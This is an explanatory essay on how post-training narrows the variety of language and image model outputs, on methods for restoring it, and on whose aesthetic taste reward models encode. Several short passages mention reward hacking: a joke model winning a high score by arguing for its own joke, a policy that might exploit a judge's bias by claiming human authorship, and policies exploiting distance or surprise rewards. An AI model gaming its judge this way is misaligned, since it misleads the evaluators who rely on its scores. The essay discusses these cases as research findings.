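*Artificial Hivemind* and *StoryScope* examine finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made the outputs alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how different their meanings were:

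| | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Think lost most of its variety before anyone applied a reward, probably because its supervised examples came from only two other models. Instruct learned from more sources and lost less at that stage, but more during DPO.

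On a story-writing task, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. A judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Some of the lost variety may have been worthless, since incoherent stories also differ from one another.

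Reinforcement learning on aesthetic rewards could still reduce variety. Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded things like correct answers and working code, and RL-Zero had no reward for good stories. DPO is the closer comparison because it learns from preferences, and its effect varied with the training before it.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that much of the change came early. They measured how surprising each family's stories were, per token, to the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this measure by 24.9% for Zephyr and 9.2% for OLMo-2. DPO did not lower it further, although the stories were still more predictable to each family's own trained model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training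 data. But it also cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, so the result evidently depends on the data.

The clearest evidence against aesthetic rewards comes from images. Barceló and colleagues found that generated faces became more alike after training on an aesthetic score alone, and training with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty produced nearly identical pictures. Reward training can therefore destroy variety by itself, but in language models much of the variety may already be gone before reward training begins.

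### Asking for variety

A user can recover some variety by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, *Verbalized Sampling*, asks for five responses and the probability of each, instead of asking for one response five times. If the most likely answer to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, repeating the request will mostly produce that joke. The most likely answer to a request for five jokes and their probabilities should instead be a list of different jokes. For more variety, a user can ask only for responses with probabilities below 0.10.

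For poems, stories and jokes, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. The paper also reports that human evaluation scores rose by 25.7% and that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Quality fell when a model had to produce too many candidates at once, so the researchers spread large requests over several calls.

The benefit of stating probabilities is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared asking for all the answers with and without probabilities, on questions that have many correct answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain list reached 89.8% coverage and the list with probabilities reached 84.3%. With a small Llama model, the plain list reached 88.6% and the list with probabilities 89.8%. These questions differ from requests for stories, but the results suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking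 for several answers together.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt while still asking for one metaphor. In one version, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and in another, to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not measure quality.

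### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety directly. The simplest way is to add a term to each rollout's reward for being different from the rest of its group:

$$R_i = q_i + \lambda d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \text{distance}(y_i, y_j),$$

where q_i is quality and λ sets the value of being different. Suppose a group contains three near-identical linocuts that score 8 and one photo collage that scores 7.5. Let the distance be 0 between linocuts and 1 between a linocut and the collage. With λ = 1, each linocut earns 8 + 1/3 = 8.33 and the collage earns 8.5, so training makes collages more likely.

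The bonus shrinks as collages become common. In a large group with a share p of collages, a linocut gets a reward of 8 + p and a collage gets 7.5 + (1 − p). The two rewards are equal at p = 0.25, where average quality is 7.875, or 0.125 points lower than with linocuts alone. If λ is 0.5 or less, the bonus can't make up for the collage's lower score, and only linocuts remain. A very large λ would bring the shares close to half each and lower average quality by about 0.25 points.

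Multiplying quality by distance stops a worthless poster from earning anything, but it can penalize good work more. In the group of four, each linocut would earn 8 × 1/3 = 2.67, so a poor but unusual poster with a score of 3 would earn more.

A policy can exploit a distance measure as well as a quality score. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's stories were much more varied in wording than the base model's but more alike in meaning. A bonus for varied wording would have rewarded that change. Measuring meaning is better but still crude, since the different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' study had a similarity of about 0.7. GRPO's normalization also makes small errors in distance count as much as large differences when all the posters in a group have nearly the same quality.

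To counter the collapse, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which examples DPO learns from. The model generates a pool of responses for a request, and the developer picks the most unusual response among the good ones as the winner and the most common response among the bad ones as the loser:

$$w = \arg\max_{r(y)\,\ge\,\tau_{\text{high}}} d(y), \qquad l = \arg\min_{r(y)\,\le\,\tau_{\text{low}}} d(y).$$

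With an upper threshold of 7, the collage would win even though each linocut has a higher score. Passing over the best response lowers quality, but the threshold limits the loss. The method's developers report more varied stories at similar win rates. But the threshold relies on the scorer, so a bad response that the scorer overrates can win because it is unusual.

*Creative Preference Optimization*, by Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025), instead changes how much each pair counts. It multiplies the DPO loss by a weight based on the winner's novelty, variety, surprise and quality:

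$$-\big(\lambda_n n_w + \lambda_d d_w + \lambda_s s_w + \lambda_q q_w\big)\,\log \sigma(\cdots),$$

where the dots stand for the usual comparison between winner and loser. A positive weight never reverses a human choice, so an unusual story that people rejected does not become a winner. This makes the method safer for quality than a bonus for being different, but it can only emphasise good surprises that are already in the data. Ismayilzada and colleagues report more novel and varied output with high quality. The cost appears when the weights disagree: emphasising surprise leaves less influence for pairs that teach ordinary craft.

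For diffusion models, Barceló and colleagues protect variety by leaving the early denoising steps alone. They take a finished picture, add noise up to an intermediate step, generate several versions from there and train only on the remaining steps. The picture's overall structure is already settled, so the policy can't raise its reward by giving every face the same one. An automatic version of the method chooses the starting step t with the highest value of

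$$(R_t - R_{t+1}) - \beta D_t,$$

where the first part is the improvement in reward and D_t measures how far the pictures have moved from the starting ones. Here β sets the penalty for that movement. The researchers report better variety with no loss of average reward on faces. The price is less control over composition, which a developer may also want to improve. If the original generator puts every festival poster's title in a bad place, training only the later steps may not move it.

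### Why surprise is not enough

A generator can produce varied work without producing anything new, such as ten different clichés. An obvious reward for novelty is *surprise*, −log p(y), which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. A policy trained on surprise alone would learn to produce noise, because a string of random characters is about as surprising as text can be.

Milder versions of the problem appear in practice. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) steered a model slightly away from its most obvious next words while it wrote stories. A judge's overall scores improved, but its ratings for overwrought and purple prose tended to rise too. Rewarding jokes for originality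 also produced absurd jokes.

Asking a judge to reward creativity is not a simple fix for lost variety. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, every trained judge failed a basic test when asked which of two texts was "more creative". One preferred the words of a story in random order to the story itself 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which text was "better". These were small models that had to answer with one letter, but the test is easy enough to run on any judge before using it to reward novelty.

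The usual definition of creativity requires both novelty and value. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed a different way to separate interesting novelty from noise. His reward is *compression progress*, the amount by which an observer's description of a work shrinks as the observer learns from it:

$$R(y) = L_{\text{before}}(y) - L_{\text{after}}(y),$$

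where L is the length of the description in bits. A listener hearing a fugue for the first time might need to remember every note. After noticing that the second voice repeats the first, the listener can store one melody and a rule for repeating it.

| Work | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, with a pattern the observer can learn | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
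| Already familiar | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The creator earns no reward for noise, which has no pattern to learn, or for a familiar work, whose pattern the observer has already learned. The reward for a successful work also stops once the observer understands it, so the creator has to find something new.

A language model can serve as the observer, since it needs −log₂ p(y) bits to encode a text y. However, a large network can memorise noise. If it trains on 1,000 random bits until it can reproduce them, their description appears to shrink to almost nothing, and the reward is nearly 1,000 bits. To avoid this, a developer could count the bits needed to describe the change in the network, or measure progress on other works with the same pattern. Either method adds to the computation already needed to update an observer for every rollout. Learnable patterns also need not be beautiful, so a list of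 numbers made with a hidden rule might earn more than a good poem.

Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi's 2025 paper *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* includes value in the reward. For a request x and an output y, the basic form is

$$R(x,y) = \lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term measures value by how easily a language model can recover the request from the output. The second measures originality by how unlikely the output is given that request. A conventional poem about the sea scores well on value but poorly on originality, while an unusual one that is still recognisably about the sea can score well on both. Franceschelli and Musolesi tested the reward on poetry and mathematical problems and reported improvements in both.

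The balance between the terms is delicate. If λ_v and λ_o are both 1 and the probabilities are consistent, Bayes' theorem reduces the reward to

$$\log p(x) - \log p(y).$$

For a fixed request, this rewards only the general improbability of the output, so noise again scores highest. Giving value more weight or adjusting for length changes this result, and a KL penalty can also keep the policy from producing noise.

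Both terms also depend on the model that calculates the probabilities. A model trained mostly on sonnets would rate free verse as original, while one trained on contemporary poetry would not. A poem that repeats the word "sea" in every line would score well on value because the request is easy to recover from it, but a subtler poem may score poorly if the model misses its imagery. Compression progress depends on the observer too. A beginner can learn from a tune that a musician already knows, but may hear only noise in one that the musician can learn from.

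## Whose taste the reward encodes

A musician and a beginner can disagree about whether a tune is good, and each can be right about their own taste. A reward model usually gives the tune a single score. That score can be misspecified as a reward even if it exactly matches the average of the annotators' ratings, because training on it may give neither listener what they want.

### What averaging does

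Suppose two equally large groups of viewers rate three posters:

| Poster | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A reward model trained on these ratings with squared error learns each poster's average rating, so the generator learns to make C, which is nobody's favourite. The model's score for A equals its average rating but is 3.5 points off every viewer's own rating. Reinforcement learning also turns C's small lead into a large one. If the reference model makes all three posters equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, C makes up about 99% of the optimal policy's output.

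Pairwise comparisons give a different result. Group 1 ranks the posters A, C, B, and group 2 ranks them B, C, A, so viewers split evenly on each pair. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score. Training no longer favours C, but the reward also does not reflect how much each group likes its favourite.

The team behind FLUX.1 Krea makes the same argument about real users. *the rise of opinionated models* quotes the team's example of one person who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. A model could easily learn either taste, but merging the two preferences weakens both, so the result pleases neither person. The team limits this argument to aesthetics and thinks more varied data helps with legible text and correct anatomy.

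*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) reports that mixing tastes led to simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and uniform colours, so the team trained towards one artistic direction instead. It also reports that fewer than a million carefully chosen examples were enough for a large improvement, and that their quality mattered more than their number.

BFL says people like the resulting model about as much as the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro], but the announcement gives no figures. If the claim is right, it supports the Krea team's choice of data more than its theory, because the model has kept its general appeal. The older scorers may have predicted public taste badly. The Krea team complains that the LAION predictor favours women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, which is a separate fault from averaging.

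### How much taste people share

The harm done by averaging depends on how much people differ. Person u's rating of picture i can be written as

$$y_{ui} = q_i + p_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui},$$

where q is the appeal that everyone sees in the picture, p is the person's own taste, and ε is whatever changes from one day to the next. A universal reward can learn q at best. Asking people to rate the same pictures twice separates p from ε, because lasting tastes show up both times.

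Johannes Hönekopp did this for faces in his 2006 study *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* and found that private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. Earlier researchers had seen more agreement because they relied on a statistic that describes averages over many raters. If shared and private taste have equal variance and there is no other noise, the average of n ratings has a reliability of

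$$\frac{0.5\,n}{1 + 0.5\,(n-1)},$$

which is 0.95 for 20 raters. The average rating is therefore very stable, yet a perfect prediction of it would explain only half of the variation in one person's ratings.

People seem to disagree more about art than about faces. In *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture*, Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed strongly about faces and natural landscapes but differed much more about architecture and artworks. A single reward for all users is therefore a less reliable guide for paintings, and probably for posters, than for portraits and landscape photographs.

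Readers can agree well about some qualities of a novel. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (van Cranenburgh and Bod, 2017) used a survey in which about 14,000 people rated how literary recent Dutch-language bestsellers were. A model that used only features of the text explained 61.2% of the variation in the novels' average ratings. Adding the genre, the author's gender and whether the book was a translation raised this to 76.0%. Like the reliability of 0.95 in the example above, these figures describe averages and don't measure how much individual readers differ. A reader can also find a novel very literary and dislike it.

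Versions of the model based on word pairs and sentence structure underestimated Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* by about two points on a seven-point scale. van Cranenburgh and Bod suggest that the model doesn't detect the novel's craft because its sentences are short and its words common. Using such a score as a reward might therefore push a generative model toward longer sentences.

### Asking for an ugly picture

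Asking a generator for an unattractive image tests whether general taste overrides an explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for faults such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Each generator drew one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite.

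HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the original caption. A large drop means that the generator really did make a less conventionally attractive picture:

| Starting model | Further training | Drop in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 3.2 |
| | HPSv2.1 and CLIP, with DanceGRPO | 1.1 |
| | Pref-GRPO | 2.8 |
| Less heavily tuned FLUX | Krea's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 5.2 |
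| | GenEval | 4.9 |
| | PickScore | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Unpublished | 9.4 |

The DanceGRPO model was the least responsive. In about 64% of cases, its second picture matched the rewritten request no better than its first, according to a judge model that agreed closely with people. Training on PickScore also made the pictures prettier, but it didn't significantly reduce how often the second picture matched the request better than the first. So aesthetic training can make a generator ignore such requests, but the size of the effect depends on the reward and the amount of training. Krea's model did best in the FLUX family, although Guo and colleagues can't tell whether its opinionated data or its starting model was responsible.

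The scorers faced a similar test. They saw the rewritten request and both pictures, and had to give the higher score to the picture that fitted the request better:

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |

CLIP and BLIP are much simpler than HPSv3, so HPSv3's poor result can't be because the requests were too hard to interpret. PickScore is an exception, and its result shows that training on preferences doesn't have to reduce performance this much.

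Guo and colleagues also generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited face above the happy one 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. A generator trained on such a score would learn to make expressions more positive than the prompt requested. The DanceGRPO model did roughly that. It drew happy faces on request but often gave neutral or even positive expressions to people who were supposed to be angry.

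The paper's most striking example, the score of 5.23 that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, is weaker evidence. Typical polished AI images score 10 to 15, and about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. But scores for different prompts are hard to compare, since HPSv3 learned mostly from pairs of images for the same prompt. The low score could also accurately predict people's preferences, because many might choose a glossier picture for the same description. In that case, the scorer is working as designed but its target is wrong, which is also Guo and colleagues' view.

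One test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and extreme exposure. For each photograph, a model generated a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the same prompt, which asked for the effect, so different prompts could not account for the gap in scores. It rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the photograph imitated damaged or ageing film.

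The paper connects these results to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*, in which a simple measure replaces a rich value in people's reasoning, as when someone who wanted to be healthy ends up caring about their step count. The concept applies better to people than to a generator, which has no richer idea of beauty for a score to replace. A developer who wanted to help artists may start choosing between versions of a model by their HPSv3 scores, and eventually do so without looking at the pictures.

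### Who supplied the judgments

The taste a scorer encodes depends partly on who judged the pictures and partly on which judgments the developers kept. According to Guo and colleagues, 88.95% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40 years old. Annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 80% of test comparisons, and the developers dropped pairs without strong agreement.

The filter for agreement probably matters more than the viewers' ages. In the example with posters A, B and C, every pair splits the viewers evenly, so the filter would remove all three pairs. Adding more people over 40 to the pool wouldn't bring them back. The filter therefore removes real differences in taste as well as careless mistakes.

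Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the LAION predictor's ratings to three narrow groups: members of an English-language photography site, 294 AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers. The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings in their group's dataset, where most pictures had only one rating.

Each photograph had about 200 votes, but members were judging it as an entry in a themed contest. Photographs in contests about unpleasant subjects such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned from these scores without the themes, so it could easily have learned to rate frightening pictures as bad. Photographs that divided the voters were often unconventional, but the developers averaged the votes, so a photograph that half the voters loved could get the same score as one that everybody found mediocre.

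To see what the predictor had learned, Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They counted how many reached 6.5, a common threshold for choosing high-quality training images:

| Artist or genre | Works | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès (Paris street scenes) | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard (Paris street scenes) | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
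| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |
| All abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |

Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art reached the threshold. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect Western taste.

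The evidence for a bias towards realistic, two-dimensional pictures is stronger. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, although it is central to the western tradition, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached 6.5. Many of the museum's low-scoring images are photographs of objects, so their medium may explain much of the apparent preference between cultures. Either bias would still remove African sculpture from training data that a developer filters by score.

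Taylor and colleagues also examined captions in LAION's collection of about 1.2 billion images. Images were more likely than expected to pass the threshold if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Some of these counts are tiny, with only nine passing captions containing "transgender" or its plural. Captions also don't always describe who is in a picture. But the result for women is based on 15,706 passing captions and agrees with what the Krea team noticed independently.

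### Why a general taste can be a good default

Someone who types only "a cat on a chair" hasn't specified a style, so the generator has to supply one. In that case, C is a sensible choice in the three-poster example. It gets a 6 from every viewer, while A and B each get a 9 from half the viewers and a 2 from the rest, for an average of 5.5. Developers can also use general preference to learn what most people agree on, such as that a face shouldn't be smeared by accident.

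Guo and colleagues accept general preference as a default, provided that a user's request for something else overrides it. They also argue that a model can follow unusual requests without making worse ordinary pictures, and cite Nano Banana, which they found good at both. Their rule seems right for explicit requests, but it leaves open what to do for users who have an unusual taste and don't describe it in every prompt.

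Guo and colleagues are concerned about *reversed alignment*, in which people gradually adopt the taste of the generator they use. That would make a generator's default taste partly self-fulfilling, since later annotators would have learned to like what earlier models produced. Guo and colleagues argue this but don't test it. A study could follow people who use different generators for several months and see whether their choices between unfamiliar pictures diverge.

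A generator can often avoid the compromise by showing both A and B and letting the user pick, so that everybody gets a poster they rate 9. This works only if training has preserved enough variety for both to appear.

### Experts, ordinary readers and labels

One alternative to average taste is the taste of people who know the medium well. David Hume defended a version of this in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He thought good critics need sound sense, the ability to perceive small differences, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Where such critics agree, he took their joint verdict as the standard.

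*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows that the choice of readers can change the result. Writers with graduate training and several leading AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked only from prompts, experts strongly preferred the human passages (the odds ratio for AI writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference). Lay readers had no such clear preference, so a reward based on their choices would not have reflected a difference that was obvious to experts.

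The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works. Experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style, and lay readers' preferences shifted the same way. Fine-tuning had removed habits, such as clichés, that had made the earlier passages recognizable as AI writing. The training used imitation rather than a reward, but the result supports the Krea team's view that aiming at one definite taste can work better than aiming at everybody's. The passages had at most 450 words, so the study doesn't show that the same holds for a whole novel.

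Experts have prejudices too, and Hume's last condition is hard to meet when readers know who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and language models chose the version that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped:

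| Share choosing the GPT-4 version | 556 people | 13 language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3 points. The effect on the models was about as large when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't explain it. The task was to recognise a style rather than to pick the more enjoyable text, but there is little reason to expect enjoyment to be less sensitive to labels.

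Developers should therefore hide authorship from both human judges and judge models. A policy could also learn to exploit this bias, for example by adding a note that a human novelist wrote the story. Haverals and Martin didn't test claims made inside the text, but the joke-writing model earned a high score by arguing for its own joke, so a judge might believe such claims.

Hume recognised another limit of expert standards. He thought some differences in taste were blameless because they come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. In his example, a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Even a panel of ideal critics would leave part of p in the earlier formula unexplained, and a developer would still have to choose which tradition the critics should come from.

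### Fitting the reward to the user or the request

A developer can try to learn each user's taste. *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* introduces a dataset for adjusting photographs to individual taste, with about 60,000 choices from 767 people, or roughly 78 each. The paper reports that comparisons alone are enough to learn something about a person's preferences. A scorer for one user can combine a shared score with a correction learned from that user's choices.

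Many users won't make even 78 comparisons. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (Ni, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents PEARL, a system that instead reads a user's existing Amazon reviews or Instagram posts and writes a description for a fixed image generator. A second model compares the resulting picture with the user's history and revises the description. For example, PEARL might show a flashlight on a hiking trail to someone who reviews camping gear, and in an engine bay to someone who repairs cars.

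PEARL improved on earlier methods by an average of 15% across measures of personalisation, but these come from automatic tests and judge models, so they don't show that the users would have liked the pictures. Ni and colleagues also measure picture quality with the LAION predictor, so even on a benchmark for individual taste, pictures score higher for matching the taste of a few hundred enthusiasts and a photography site. A purchase history may also reveal more about someone's hobbies than about their taste, since a keen camper could easily prefer minimalist drawings to pictures of tents.

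Personal rewards can also limit people to their past preferences. A system that has learned someone's liking for pale watercolours will rarely show them a dark etching that might have changed their mind. Adjustable attributes avoid this by leaving the choice with the user, who might ask for less brightness or more detail. Guo and colleagues describe AttriCtrl, which lets users control such attributes separately, but note that it covers only a few and doesn't deal with intentional ugliness.

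Krea's earlier model, FLUX.1 Krea, offered one strong taste in place of the average, whereas Krea 2 is meant to offer a choice of many. In announcing Krea 2, Krea (2026) complains that most image models default to something polished and safe. In its technical report, the company says it wants a model that can span many aesthetics and that creators can control, though it still trains the model with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Krea says that users can guide, mix and adjust styles as they would in a design tool. These are the company's descriptions of its own product. Such controls help most when users already know what they want and which setting produces it.

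Scoring a picture against its request needs no information about the user. With the earlier split of a score into match m(x, c) and general appeal a(x), the reward could be

$$R(x, c) = m(x, c) + \lambda(c)\, a(x),$$

with a small λ when the request says how the picture should look and a larger one when it doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a blurred, gloomy street. A faithful picture scores 0.9 for match and 0.2 for appeal, while a clean, sunny one scores 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the sunny street wins by 1.3 to 1.1. With λ = 0.2, the gloomy one wins by 0.94 to 0.66. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL already changes the weights of its rewards with the type of prompt, so such a rule would not be a large step.

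The match is hard to measure for unusual styles. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the version of Stable Diffusion trained on GenEval's object checks handled unattractive requests only slightly better than the original. A reward would have to include the requested mood and style explicitly. BLIP and CLIP recognised these well, but they can't identify the best of twenty pictures of gloomy streets. That choice still depends on someone's taste, and a scorer trained mostly on cheerful, polished pictures is poorly suited to making it.

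According to Guo and colleagues' summary of her 2024 work, the philosopher Alice Helliwell argues that we might not want AI to align fully with human aesthetic values, partly because of how this could affect creativity. Art history offers some support for her view. Viewers first rejected Expressionism and abstract art for breaking the rules of their time, so a reward trained on those viewers' preferences would have taught a generator to avoid both. However, most rejected work never becomes admired, and Helliwell's argument doesn't give developers a way to recognise the exceptions in advance.
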